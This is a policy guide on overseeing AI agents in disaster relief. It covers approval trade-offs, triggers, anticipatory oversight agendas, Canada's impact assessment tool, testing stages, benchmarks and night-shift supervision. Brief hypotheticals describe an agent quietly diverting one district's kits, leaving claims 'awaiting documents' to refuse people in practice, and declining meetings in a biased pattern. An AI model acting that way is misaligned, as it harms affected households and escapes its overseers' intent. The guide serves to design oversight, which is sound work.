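The questions about law and competing groups come first because a quick, reversible action can still be unlawful or unfair. If neither rules the agent out, the authority can weigh severity, reversibility and time together. The agent can act alone where mistakes are small or easy to undo, or where waiting for a human check would do more harm than the check would prevent, but otherwise it should only propose actions.

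### When approval is worth the delay

A simple calculation helps with that weighing. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, c the share of errors that reviewers catch, H the harm of an error and D the harm of waiting for the review. On average, approval prevents p × c × H of harm, so it is worth the delay when

p × c × H > D

We can measure harm in household-days, each being one household going without water for a day. Suppose 2% of the agent's actions are wrong (p = 0.02), reviewers catch half the errors (c = 0.5), and each review makes 48 households wait an extra hour (D = 2 household-days).

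If a wrong dispatch would leave 500 households without water for a day, H = 500. Approval then prevents 5 household-days of harm on average and causes 2, so it is worthwhile. If the worst outcome is that a truck with 80 kits arrives six hours late, H = 20. Approval then prevents only 0.2 household-days of harm and still causes 2. Approval breaks even at H = 200.

These numbers are illustrative. An authority would have to estimate p and c from tests and exercises, and p could be much higher on the first night of a flood, when damage reports are incomplete. Reviewers' performance matters as much. Even with H = 500, approval isn't worthwhile if they catch fewer than one error in five.

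Reviewers also reject some correct actions. If they reject 1% of them and each rejection loses 100 household-days, approval loses about one more household-day on average. Approval would still be worthwhile for H = 500, saving 5 household-days for every 3 lost.

The result also depends on what the official reviews. Suppose the agent reroutes 30 trucks and an error on any one of them would cause 20 household-days of harm. Approving each truck separately isn't worth the delay. But if all 30 routes rely on the same damage map, a wrong map could cause 600 household-days of harm. An official who checks the map while crews load the trucks might prevent 6 household-days of harm on average and delay hardly anyone. The authority should look for shared inputs to check before it adds approvals to later steps.

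### Five actions in the four districts

Suppose the minister has chosen equal shares for the four districts. District A is due 3,000 water kits, B 2,000, C 1,000 and D 1,500. The table sorts five actions the agent might consider.

| Action | Legal discretion | Severity | Reversibility | Time available | Groups in conflict | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reroute a truck to the same destination | Little | A late delivery | Usually within hours | Minutes | No | Agent |
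| Move 200 kits between depots | Some, over the release of stock | Up to 200 households wait | About a day | Hours | Only if a district's share changes | Agent within a daily limit, otherwise proposal |
| Cut a district's share | Usually | Hundreds of households go without | Not for the days missed | Hours | Yes | Proposal if the published rule calls for the cut, otherwise reserved |
| Refuse a household | Often | Severe for that household | Only by paying late | Days | Sometimes | Reserved |
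| Change the objective | Yes | Every district affected | Not for supplies already used | Usually weeks before a disaster | Yes | Reserved to the minister |

Rerouting is a safe action for the agent only while the truck's load and destination stay the same. If the agent diverts a truck from C to A because the road to A is better, it has cut C's share, even if the action is labeled rerouting.

If a wrong depot transfer makes 200 households wait a day, H = 200, the break-even point at which approval prevents as much harm as it causes. If bringing the kits back takes two days, approval becomes worthwhile. The authority also needs a daily limit, since an agent that may move 200 kits at a time could otherwise move 2,000 in ten transfers without approval.

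A cut in a district's share needs a person's approval even when the agent has applied the rule correctly. If District D under-reports its need, the rule cuts its delivery to 600 kits, but an official who knows that D's phone network is down would reject the cut. If the agent proposes departing from equal shares, no published rule covers the trade-off, so the incident commander has to decide, within the powers the minister has given her.

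For household grants, the agent can pay clear claims if the law allows it and send doubtful ones to a caseworker. Nava PBC, a company that works on public benefits, points out that caseworkers are responsible for what an agent does but their clients live with the consequences. A family wrongly denied a grant can't correct the mistake on its own. The agent could also refuse people in practice by leaving their claims marked "awaiting documents". The authority can prevent this by sending a person every claim still unpaid after, say, two days.

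Changing the weights or tie-breaks in the software changes the objective, so the agent should not have permission to edit them. If the minister expects conditions to change during the flood, she can approve a second objective in advance, such as giving priority to households with no other source of water if the wells become contaminated. The incident commander then only has to decide whether that has happened.

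### Why the calculation cannot settle law or fairness

Suppose the agent considers taking 200 kits from C. A has a better road, so the truck time saved would be enough to deliver 800 kits there. Two hundred households would lose water and 800 would gain it. Measured in total household-days, the cut does no harm, so the calculation gives no reason to require an official's approval.

But adding up household-days applies the "most households" objective, which the minister rejected when she chose equal shares. She could weight households in C more heavily, but choosing the weight is the same political decision.

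The calculation also leaves out legal authority. A low error rate does not give a program the power to exercise an official's discretion. Australia's 964 automatic cancellations would have been unlawful even if an official would have made the same decision in every case.

### The case for more autonomy

Waiting for approval can do more harm than the mistakes it prevents. In *The Agentic State*, a white paper for the Global Government Technology Centre Berlin, Ilves, Kilian and colleagues (2025) argue that governments respond to crises too slowly because agencies work in separate command structures, update dashboards by hand and can't combine their data quickly. They want AI to begin the response before officials can react, by raising alert levels, dispatching repair teams, answering requests for help and sending out the first public messages. Officials would have more time to think because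 they would supervise decisions instead of making them.

The equal-shares plan for the four districts serves 7,500 households. If every truck waits an hour while an official reads the plan, the delay adds about 312 household-days without water. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.5, the wait is justified only if an error would add more than 31,000 household-days without water, which is equivalent to every household in the plan going without for over four days.

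An authority can avoid most of that delay and still require approval. The official can read the plan while crews load the trucks, or release the first trucks to every district and check the rest. The need for speed is a stronger argument against approvals that keep loaded trucks waiting than against other approvals. It is a weak reason to let software refuse a grant, since that decision normally takes days anyway, or choose an objective that the minister can set months in advance.

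Ilves and colleagues cite automated defence against denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers overload a website with traffic, as an example of an existing machine-speed response. Engineers can lift a mistaken block quickly, and frequent attacks give them many chances to measure errors. Relief officials, by contrast, rarely face large floods and can't take back water people have already drunk. Even sending out repair teams can involve a hard choice, because the pumping station they repair first determines which town has running water that night.

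The white paper presents a vision, and its crisis chapter reports no trial of an agent in a relief operation. It calls its assumptions about reliability relatively optimistic and excludes AI safety and ethics from its scope. Ilves and colleagues leave open how agents would cope with false data or failed networks, and how agents run by governments, charities and companies would avoid working against each other. In their chapter on rulemaking, they say people must be able to contest or override high-risk decisions as they happen.

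Other guidance favours starting with low-stakes work. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall* reports that a World Economic Forum framework mapped 70 government functions and found half of them ready for agents. Appointment management, document validation and public information led the list, none of which requires deciding which communities receive relief.

Some decisions are still both urgent and contested, such as sending scarce trucks to C before a flood closes its road. Officials can make part of that decision before the flood.

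### Deciding in advance through triggers

A trigger is a threshold that releases money or supplies once data cross it. People decide in advance what the threshold is, how much to release and who receives it, so nobody has to reopen those questions when the trigger is met.

Malawi's government uses triggers to extend its Social Cash Transfer Program to more households during droughts. *Technical Analysis to Inform the Trigger Design for Adaptive Safety Nets* (Choularton, Mookerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes the work behind the design, which the World Bank supported. Aid had usually come during the lean season, from October to March, when food was already scarce. The government wanted to pay before then, while families could still stock up at low prices, so it needed a measurement during the rainy season that would predict hunger months later.

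The team reviewed 15 satellite data sources and tested eight drought indexes against crop yields and records of food insecurity. It also considered how soon the data became available, whether outsiders could see how the provider processed the data, and how easy they were to understand. Those criteria matter for accountability because a member of parliament can check a rainfall threshold more easily than a complicated model of crop losses.

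Choularton and colleagues presented three options to the government. One would release money if rainfall over 30 days between November and January fell below 50–60% of normal, depending on the district. Officials would know the result by the first week of February. If normal rainfall were 200 mm and the threshold 50%, a district with 99 mm would qualify and one with 101 mm would not. Another option would pay half the money below 45% of normal and all of it below 30%, so crossing either threshold would change the payment by only half the money. But it covers the whole season, so officials would not have the final result until mid-April.

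The government asked for thresholds that a drought would cross about once every three years, partly so that the scheme would pay out during the project and people could see it work. A stricter threshold would save money for worse droughts but leave more families without help in moderate ones. Rainfall records can show how often each threshold would have released money, but not which choice is right.

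The design also includes a second trigger in case the satellite data miss a drought, as Malawi's insurance model did in 2016. One option uses a food-security classification published in March. In another, experts review several kinds of evidence and agree on a recommendation. Expert review leaves cases that rainfall data capture poorly to human judgement, but it takes longer and gives people more opportunity to argue for their own district.

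In the first year, 2021/22, the rains came exceptionally late and planting failed in several areas. The mechanism released money, and the government helped about 74,000 households in three districts.

The United Nations used a similar method for floods in Bangladesh in July 2020. Aid agencies prepared when a forecast showed a more than 50% chance of a one-in-five-year flood on the Jamuna River. The threshold for acting was a five-day forecast that the river would rise 0.85 metres above its official danger level. The UN's emergency fund supplied the money, and the World Food Programme sent about $53 to each of more than 23,000 households by mobile phone before the flood peaked.

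*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople et al., 2021) found that households that received the payments were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that received nothing. Recipients were also eating better three months later. The programme did not choose recipients at random, so other differences between the households may explain part of the result. Because the comparison households received no payment at all, the study can't show how much of the benefit came from paying early.

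Neither scheme needed an agent to exercise judgement, because a fixed-rule program can compare rainfall or a river forecast with a threshold. An agent could help by collecting the forecasts, booking trucks and contacting households, but it should not be able to change the threshold or switch to another data source.

For the four districts, the minister could decide that the agent must send 500 kits to C immediately if a forecast shows the road there flooding within 12 hours. This takes 20 truck-hours and delivers half of C's share. Some households in A and B would wait longer, and the road might not flood after all. The minister can explain that choice to them before the season starts, and the duty officer doesn't have to make it during the emergency.

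### Oversight before the agent acts

A trigger covers one foreseeable event, but an agent may take hundreds of small actions that nobody listed. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes anticipatory oversight to address the weaknesses of step-by-step approval and after-the-fact review. Under this proposal, the person in charge writes down the conditions for the agent's work (a "normative agenda") before it starts, inspects what the agent did and then revises the conditions.

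An agenda contains four kinds of instruction, which could look like this for the water kits:

| Part of the agenda | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Purposes | Deliver equal shares of need to the four districts |
| Authorisation boundaries | Move at most 200 kits at a time and 400 a day without approval |
| Considerations | Treat a low count from a district without phone signal as missing data |
| Escalation triggers | Call the duty officer if a district's coverage falls 10 points below the average |

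An escalation trigger brings a person back into the decision, whereas the triggers in Malawi and Bangladesh released money. The agenda therefore still depends on live supervision, but it specifies when the agent should ask for it.

Baum and colleagues illustrate the need for such conditions with a hypothetical agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It declines meetings when her calendar is full or the topic seems minor. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week it turns away mostly students, because they tend to ask at short notice. She would object to that pattern, but she can't see it in any single refusal.

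A relief agent could do the same to C. Suppose it diverts 50 of C's kits to A whenever the road to C is slow. After ten diversions, C has lost 500 of its 1,000 kits. An official who reviewed each truck might have accepted every diversion. An escalation trigger set at a total loss of 100 kits would require the agent to stop after the second diversion.

Inspection may also reveal priorities that officials held but never wrote down. At the end of the first day, the incident commander might find that the agent delivered to homes before shelters because the agenda didn't mention shelters. She can then add an instruction for the next day. Baum and colleagues want these revisions to take effect quickly. They also want the person inspecting the agent's records to be able to read them, so a million machine-readable justifications would not be enough.

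Baum and colleagues also argue that the person in charge must answer for harm within her role even if she did nothing wrong. On the opposing view, which they attribute to the philosopher David Shoemaker, she can't be answerable for harm she had no opportunity to prevent in that situation. They reply that she had an earlier opportunity, when she chose the precautions. Being answerable means she owes an explanation, and she may be able to show that nobody should blame her.

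This philosophical account does not test whether written agendas prevent harm. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control if officials complete them only to satisfy a regulator. Their analysis of responsibility covers one person supervising one or more agents, but not institutions or shared oversight, and a relief authority is an institution in which several people share oversight. The authority would have to use its responsibility table to divide the agenda. For example, the minister could set the purposes and the agency head could set the boundaries.

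Practical guidance for governments also recommends doing this work before deployment. The Urban Institute's *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (2026) advises American state and local agencies on oversight, security, transparency and accountability for agents. A federal summary recommends it to agencies that run cash assistance for poor families, to help them work out where AI would improve operations and where human review remains essential. Those agencies handle sensitive data and make decisions that affect families, so their work is closer to awarding household relief grants than to moving water from a warehouse. A brief by GMU CARE (2026), at George Mason University, similarly advises organisations to specify in advance what triggers human review.

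Baum and colleagues conclude that an organisation should postpone using a high-risk agent if current technology can't meet their conditions for it. A relief authority can apply this separately to each kind of action. If nobody can reconstruct why the agent moved stock between depots during an exercise, the agent can still reroute trucks, but an official should approve every depot transfer until the records improve.

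## Assess the impact and test before a disaster

Before a flood, an authority should test whether an agent keeps to its limits. It can learn most of this in steps that begin on paper and involve real residents only near the end. If the agent fails a step, officials should fix the cause before going on.

They should also write down what counts as failure before they see any results. Once they have paid a supplier and announced a launch date, they will be tempted to explain a bad result away. For the four districts, the list might look like this.

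| Step | What officials do | What would count as failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impact assessment | Work out whom the agent could harm and what safeguards it needs | Nobody can name the legal authority, the worst-affected group or a manual fallback |
| Historical replay | Feed the agent data from past floods in the order they arrived | A plausible change to one unchecked assumption reverses who gets relief |
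| Simulated disaster | Let the agent act on copies of the real systems, with planted faults | It exceeds a stock limit, or a district falls 10 points below average coverage and nobody gets a call |
| Staff exercise | Have duty officers supervise the agent on a normal shift | Officers miss most planted errors, or the stop control doesn't hold the trucks |
| Limited release | Give the agent a few low-risk tasks in a real operation | Households fare worse than under the manual process, or staff can't repair an error in time |
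| Written decision | A named official decides whether to deploy | She can't point to a test result behind each permission |

M-25-21 requires American federal agencies to assess and test high-impact AI before deployment. Canada publishes a scoring method for the first step.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an impact assessment before they use software to make or support administrative decisions about people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guidance page dated May 2026, describes an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. A department fills it in at the start of the design phase and again before launch. The second time, the department checks that the answers match the system it built, and then publishes the results.

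The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2024), a draft of the tool's questions, includes several that suit relief work. They cover whether the decisions need judgement or discretion, whether their effects are reversible, how much harm people would suffer if the system wrongly included or overlooked them, and whether staff have a non-automated alternative during a long outage.

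Other questions fit agents poorly. The draft's list of capabilities covers image recognition, risk assessment, content generation and workflow automation, but has no separate entry for software that chooses its own next step. Several boxes would apply to a relief agent, but a reader could not tell from them that the agent can reserve stock.

The risk answers add up to a raw score of at most 169 points, and the mitigation answers add up to at most 77. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum (62 points), the department deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, determines which of four impact levels applies.

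The table below lists the duties for each level, taken from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft revision of the rules behind the questionnaire. The current guidance numbers some sections differently, so a department should check the duties against the text in force.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
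| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Who makes the final decision | System may | System may | A person | A person |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Analysis of effects on different groups | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation | General, published | Also reasons for each refusal | Also reasons for each refusal | Also reasons for each refusal |
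| Staff training | Basic | Basic | Technical and recurring | Technical and recurring |
| Who approves use | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The draft also requires notice to clients, legal advice from the concept stage, and tests for accuracy and bias at every level. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already required a person to make the final decision at Levels III and IV, but required no human approval at Levels I and II.

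### Scoring a relief agent

Suppose an agent approves or refuses household grants after a flood. The guidance gives the maximum score for each area but not the points for each answer, so the scores below are rough estimates.

| Area | Maximum | Estimate | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 22 | 16 | Vulnerable clients, high stakes, a target for fraud |
| System | 17 | 10 | Several capabilities, an outside supplier |
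| Algorithm | 15 | 12 | Hard to explain, variable output |
| Decision | 8 | 6 | Social assistance |
| Impact | 52 | 40 | Discretion, effects on health, late repair |
| Data | 55 | 35 | Personal information, several sources, free text and images |
| Total | 169 | 119 | |

The raw score is 119 out of 169, or 70%, which is Level III. Enough mitigation lowers the score by 15%, to about 101, or 60%, which is still Level III. At this level, a person has to make the final decision on each grant, and the head of the department has to approve the system.

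Ten more points would bring the raw score to 129, or 76%, which is Level IV. The deduction would lower it to 65%, back to Level III. The department's answers about its own safeguards would then determine whether a cabinet committee had to approve the agent. The full deduction applies at 62 mitigation points, with no partial reduction below that.

More worrying, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. If the supplier withheld everything about the agent's data, and the lowest options are worth nothing, the example would lose 35 points. Its score would drop to 84, just under 50%, and it would fall to Level II, where the software may decide on its own to refuse a family. An authority that borrows the questionnaire, which Canada licenses for reuse, should give unknown answers the highest score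 instead.

Adding up the scores for each area can also hide a severe risk. An agent with the worst possible answers on impact and no points elsewhere would score 52 ÷ 169, or 31%, and be placed in Level II. An agent that moves bulk supplies such as water between depots may score low on data because it uses no personal information, yet it can leave a whole district without water. Canada's directive might not cover that agent, because it applies to administrative decisions and related assessments about clients.

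### Who checks the answers

The department that wants the system also scores its impact. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat oversees compliance and can ask for evidence. But the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires expert review only for projects scored at Level II or higher, and it has departments select their own reviewers. A project team that scores its system too low can therefore avoid the experts who might have noticed the error.

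The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning system for the employment insurance workload. The system scored 30 points and was rated Level I, so the rules at the time didn't require peer review, notice to clients or analysis of effects on different groups. The score may be right, but a claimant who reads the assessment's published answers can't rely on a reviewer having tested them.

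Scores from different years are also hard to compare. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the officials in charge call the tool a work in progress and have changed its criteria and scoring over time. An earlier edition of the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had a maximum raw score of 126. A raw score of 30 would be 24% of that maximum but 18% of the current one.

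People the government consulted on the directive raised similar concerns. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Phase 1 of Stakeholder Engagement on the 3rd Review of the DADM* records calls for stronger oversight, better assessments, a public register of systems and a study of whether the existing requirements work. AIGS Canada, an AI safety group, went further in *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), asking for scenario planning and mandatory safety cases. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a relief agent, that evidence would have to come from tests rather than a questionnaire.

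Some departments do publish their assessments. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists, for example, one from November 2025 of a system for study permit extensions. But an auditor can't tell from the portal how many departments comply, because assessments that were never completed don't appear there. The auditor would also need a separate list of the systems in use.

### Replay past disasters

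In a historical replay, the agent receives the data that officials had during a past flood, hour by hour, including the wrong early reports. Officials then compare its plan with what they later learned about people's needs. They shouldn't treat the original deliveries as the correct answer, because the agent would then score well by repeating old mistakes. They should also change place names and dates, since a language model's training data may include accounts of a famous flood, which would let it name the town that was hit without using the reports.

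A replay tests the agent only on conditions that have already occurred. Malawi's drought insurance failed because of a change that an ordinary replay could have missed. The scheme used a fixed model, not an agent, but an agent could rely on the same kind of model.

### Malawi's drought insurance, 2015–17

An affiliate of African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency, sells drought insurance to governments. The agency's model, Africa RiskView, uses satellite rainfall data to estimate whether a reference crop got enough water, then estimates how many people the drought affected. No one inspects fields before a payment, which is meant to speed up payments.

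Malawi paid $4.7 million for a policy covering the 2015/16 season. According to *The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid, the policy would pay if the model estimated that more than 1.39 million people were affected and that helping them would cost more than $58.58 million. Malawi would then receive a share of the cost above that threshold, up to $30 million.

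A severe drought followed, and the government declared a national emergency in April 2016. In May, the government, UN agencies and charities estimated that 6.5 million people needed food assistance. The model's estimate was 20,594, and the policy paid nothing.

African Risk Capacity (2016) reports that it investigated the gap by first confirming that the model had worked as designed and that the satellite data agreed with rain gauges. It then did fieldwork and household surveys with Malawian experts, including researchers from the Centre for Agricultural and Rural Development at the Lilongwe University of Agriculture and Natural Resources.

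The surveys showed that many farmers had switched to maize that grows in 90 days, while the model assumed maize that takes 120 to 140 days. The rains that season were especially bad for the faster crop, so the model's estimate included harvests that farmers never got. With the shorter growing period, the estimate roughly matched conditions on the ground. The insurer issued an amended policy, and on 14 November 2016 it announced a payout of about $8.1 million.

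The money arrived in January 2017, about nine months after the emergency declaration and well into the hungry season. It was roughly 2% of the estimated $395 million cost of the response. Reeves calls it "too little, too late" and blames defects in the model, the data and the process for deciding on a payout. None of the government officials and other national experts he interviewed would have renewed the policy. They preferred to spend the money on social protection, irrigation or a contingency fund. Malawi did not renew the policy for the following season.

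Reeves held those interviews after the refusal and before the payout, when anger at the insurer was probably greatest. ActionAid campaigns for public alternatives to insurance, but neither this nor the timing of the interviews changes the dates or the size of the error.

The insurer published its explanation six months before ActionAid's report, although Reeves let the insurer comment on a draft of the report. The insurer maintained that the model was robust and that the fault was in a crop assumption made when Malawi customised it. Its chair, Lars Thunell, called for more care in validating the data that countries provide. But the insurer says that countries customise the model in close consultation with it, so both Malawi and the insurer had a chance to ask what farmers were planting. An authority's responsibility table should name one person to check each such assumption.

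The insurer also led the review of its own model. That is generally a weak arrangement, though in this case the review's conclusion cost the insurer $8.1 million.

### The sensitivity test that would have exposed the maize assumption

In a sensitivity test, officials change one assumption, keep everything else fixed, and see whether the decision changes. For Malawi, they could have run the model with growing periods of 90, 120 and 140 days. The insurer's correction after the disaster was in effect this test, and it changed the decision from a refusal to a payout.

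Officials didn't know before the season how much rain would fall, but they could have tested each growing period against past seasons and invented ones, such as a season with normal total rainfall but a long dry spell. In some of those seasons, the 90-day crop would probably have failed while the 130-day crop survived. A replay that kept the old crop assumption would have missed this. It might even have matched the record well, because farmers had switched only in recent years.

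The test shows that the growing period matters but not what farmers planted, so someone still has to ask them. It helps officials decide which of perhaps 50 assumptions to check with a field survey.

Geography can matter as much. Reeves describes an earlier Malawian scheme that never paid out over four years, despite droughts, because it used a national average in which good rain in one region always cancelled out drought in another. Officials could have found this flaw by analysing the same years district by district.

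The same test works for an agent. Officials can change District D's reported need, the age of the damage map or the travel time to District C, and see how the allocation changes. Any input that changes where many kits go, as D's reported need does, needs an independent check, however well the agent handles everything else.

### What two disaster benchmarks tested

A supplier may offer benchmark scores as evidence that its agent is ready. Benchmarks score many models' answers to the same tasks, which makes them useful for comparing models. Two benchmarks from 2026 deal with disasters.

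*DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could plan work with 26 software tools, including ones that classify satellite images, forecast rain, predict flood depth and assess building damage. Each of the 233 tasks described a need in ordinary language. The model had to choose the tools, order them and connect the output of one to the input of the next. Plans had between one and nine steps. A plan counted as correct only if every tool, input and connection matched the reference plan.

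The researchers tested 14 models with five planning methods. One method had the model write the whole plan at once, another had it reason first, and others had it search among several plans or alternate between reasoning and choosing tools. The range below shows each model's lowest and highest share of correct plans across the methods.

| Model | Correct plans |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 68–73% |
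| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 58–67% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 51–67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54–66% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43–66% |
| Qwen3-Max | 56–64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35–63% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58–62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 34–62% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 29–59% |
| Ministral-14B | 16–51% |
| Ministral-8B | 13–44% |
| Ministral-3B | 4–37% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16–28% |

Even the best result, 73%, means 62 of the 233 plans were wrong. The planning method made a large difference to some models, so a score for the model alone is weak evidence of how well a product will perform if it uses that model with a different method.

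The most common first mistakes were choosing the wrong tool, often one with a similar description, and connecting tools to the wrong inputs. Models also broke the required output format by writing long reasoning. Accuracy dropped sharply once a plan needed more than two steps. Errors accumulate in long plans. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would complete 90% of two-step plans but only 63% of nine-step plans.

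The scoring is strict and might reject a plan that would work. Chen and colleagues also relied only on instructions to get the right format, which a finished product could enforce. The results are dated because DisasterBench omits GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, which all appeared in September 2026. It includes no Claude model at all. Newer models may do much better, so an authority should ask for results from the exact model and version it would use.

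*GeoDisaster* (Hasan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger set of 2,921 tasks in which agents work with maps and satellite data. The tasks cover building damage (1,005), flood-safe routes (600), radar images of floods (500), several other hazards (432) and deforestation (384). In a routing task, for instance, the agent compares the fastest, safest and most balanced routes past flooded roads. The reference solutions use five tool calls on average, and the correct answers come from fixed geographic calculations.

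Hasan and colleagues report that the tasks challenge existing image-reading models and agents. To address this, they propose that a coordinating agent give each specialist agent a contract stating the subgoal, the evidence it must use, the output format and the conditions for finishing. Software can then detect missing evidence, malformed inputs or an early finish at the step where it happens. They found that training agents on these contracts improved their use of tools and evidence.

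A relief authority could borrow the idea, for example by rejecting any allocation that doesn't cite a dated damage map. The contract would catch a missing map but could accept a wrong one.

Neither benchmark tests whether an allocation is fair or lawful. None of DisasterBench's tools releases stock or chooses a recipient. An agent could pick the right flood model, connect it correctly to the damage assessment and pass the result to a rule that gives C and D nothing, and the plan would still count as correct. DisasterBench also cannot check whether an officer had the power to release the water or whether a refused family got a chance to respond.

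### Simulate the flood

Simulation lets officials test the agent's whole course of action. The authority copies the warehouse, haulier and request systems so that the agent can place orders without moving real supplies. The people running the simulation know the true need in every district, so they can spot errors that would go unseen in a live operation.

Officials might run a scenario in which district D loses its phone network and under-reports its need, as in the earlier example. If the agent accepts the report, an alarm set to go off when a district falls 10 points below average would not go off, because it uses the same wrong count. Officials could then base the alarm on an independent estimate of need and run the scenario again.

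Other test scenarios could include an outdated damage map, a false request for help, a lost connection halfway through an order, or an overnight supplier update. Officials should run each scenario several times, because an agent may choose different steps from the same data. They should examine the worst result as well as the average.

Simulation also provides more runs than history can. If the chance of a serious error in one run is p, the chance of n runs without one is

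(1 − p)^n

Ten past floods replayed without a serious error are weak evidence that an agent is safe, because an agent with a 26% chance of a serious error in each flood would still have about a 5% chance of getting through all ten. To rule out an error rate of 2% or more with 95% confidence, officials would need about 149 clean runs. The runs must also be independent and realistic. Running one flood 149 times with slightly different rainfall won't show what happens when the phone network fails.

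### Exercise the staff

The next step is to add the people who will supervise the agent. They should work a normal shift, at the hours and staffing levels of a real emergency, without knowing where the organisers have planted errors. If every third action is wrong, officers will be unusually alert. Twenty errors among 1,000 actions would match the 2% rate used earlier to calculate when approval is worth the delay.

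The exercise can estimate the share of errors that reviewing officers catch, which was missing from that calculation. For a dispatch that could leave 500 households without water for a day, approval was worthwhile only if they caught more than 20% of errors. Suppose the officers catch 8 of the 20 planted errors, or 40%. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 19%. The authority needs more exercises, or better information on the officers' screens, before it relies on their approval.

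Organisers should also press the stop control and time how long it takes to hold every truck. Then they should switch the agent off for several hours and have staff allocate water by hand. If nobody remembers how, the authority has no fallback, even if it described one in its impact assessment.

### Release the agent gradually

A limited release can begin with the agent making proposals that nobody carries out. Staff run the real operation as usual, and someone later compares their decisions with the agent's proposals. This stage adds no risk for residents, but the comparison can't show what would have happened if staff had followed the agent's plan.

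The agent can then take on a small real task, such as rerouting trucks within District A during a minor flood. District A has good roads, so staff can quickly correct a mistake. For the same reason, success there is weak evidence of how the agent would perform in District C. The authority should extend the agent's permissions one district and one kind of action at a time, and return to manual work if the agent crosses a failure line.

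People keep their rights when a relief system is called a pilot. The Government of Canada's draft counts a system as in production once it affects real clients, even during beta testing. Under that definition, the department must finish and publish the impact assessment and get approval before the first household receives a decision. Other authorities should adopt the same rule, because a wrongful refusal leaves a family just as short of money during a pilot as after full launch.

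Disasters may be too rare for a full staged release. An authority that sees one serious flood in ten years can't test each of the agent's permissions in a serious flood before relying on it. It should limit the agent to tasks already tested in minor floods and simulations, and leave the rest to staff even during a large flood, when the pressure to use the agent for everything will be strongest.

### Write down the decision

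The official who approves the agent should sign a document that lists each permission, the test that supports it and the failures that remain. The document should also include the manual process's results on the same tests. An agent that leaves D with 35% coverage when the phones fail may still do better than the night team working by hand, which might leave it with 20%. The official needs both figures, and so will the auditors who later compare the decision with what happened.

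The official deciding whether to deploy the agent can approve some actions and refuse others. For instance, she might let the agent reroute trucks but require approval for depot transfers because the agent exceeded the daily limit in two simulated floods. She should also be free to refuse the whole system. Refusing is much harder once the minister has announced a launch date, so the announcement should wait for her decision.

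The approval needs an expiry date and a list of changes that end it early, such as a new model version, a new data source or an amended law. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* similarly calls for a new impact assessment after significant modifications. Such a rule wouldn't have helped Malawi, where the farmers changed but the model didn't. So the document should also give the date someone last checked each important assumption outside the office, and name the person who will check it before the next season.

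## Supervise the system during the emergency

The official who approved the agent's permissions probably won't be present when the agent uses them. During a flood, a duty officer and a couple of colleagues will be monitoring hundreds of actions. They can protect residents only if they can change what the agent does before it causes harm, which depends on their powers, staffing and communications as well as on the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second.

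### What the duty officer needs

The duty officer needs authority to stop any action without asking first. If she has to wake the agency head at 2 a.m. to hold a convoy, the convoy will leave before she gets approval. Her managers also have to accept that some stops will turn out to be unnecessary, or she will hesitate.

The supervisor needs time, so the software must hold an irreversible order long enough for her to read it. She also needs information that the agent didn't use. If her screen shows only the damage map the agent used to make the plan, the plan will seem to fit the facts. A radio link to field teams and a phone number for each depot let her check the plan against other information.

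The supervisor's training should cover the agent's typical failures and how to allocate supplies without it. The stop control has to reach depots and drivers as well as the software.

A weakness in one of these conditions reduces the value of the others. Suppose 80% of the agent's wrong actions reach the duty officer, she notices half of those, she has authority to act on 90% of what she notices, and the stop works in time in 75% of those cases. The share of errors she prevents is

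0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 27%

An exercise that measured only the share of errors the officer noticed among those she saw would give a figure of 50%. The decision about whether approval is worth the delay should use the 27% figure instead. Raising the share she notices from 50% to 60% would bring the total to 32%. A stop control that always worked would bring it to 36%, and putting a radio in every truck may be easier than getting the officer to notice more errors.

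### A night shift in the operations centre

In an invented example, a shift at the centre serving the four districts runs from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. The agent is working towards the equal-shares plan for the water kits.

The outgoing officer spends 15 minutes on the handover. He explains which actions he blocked and why, which data are missing, which deliveries are on the road and how much of the agent's daily limits remains. The incoming officer needs the reasons because the agent may try a blocked action again. If he blocked a route to C after a driver reported a landslide, and the agent's map still shows the road open, the same route may reappear on the screen at 10:20. The incoming officer then signs for the agent's authority to act. Until she signs, the agent can only make proposals.

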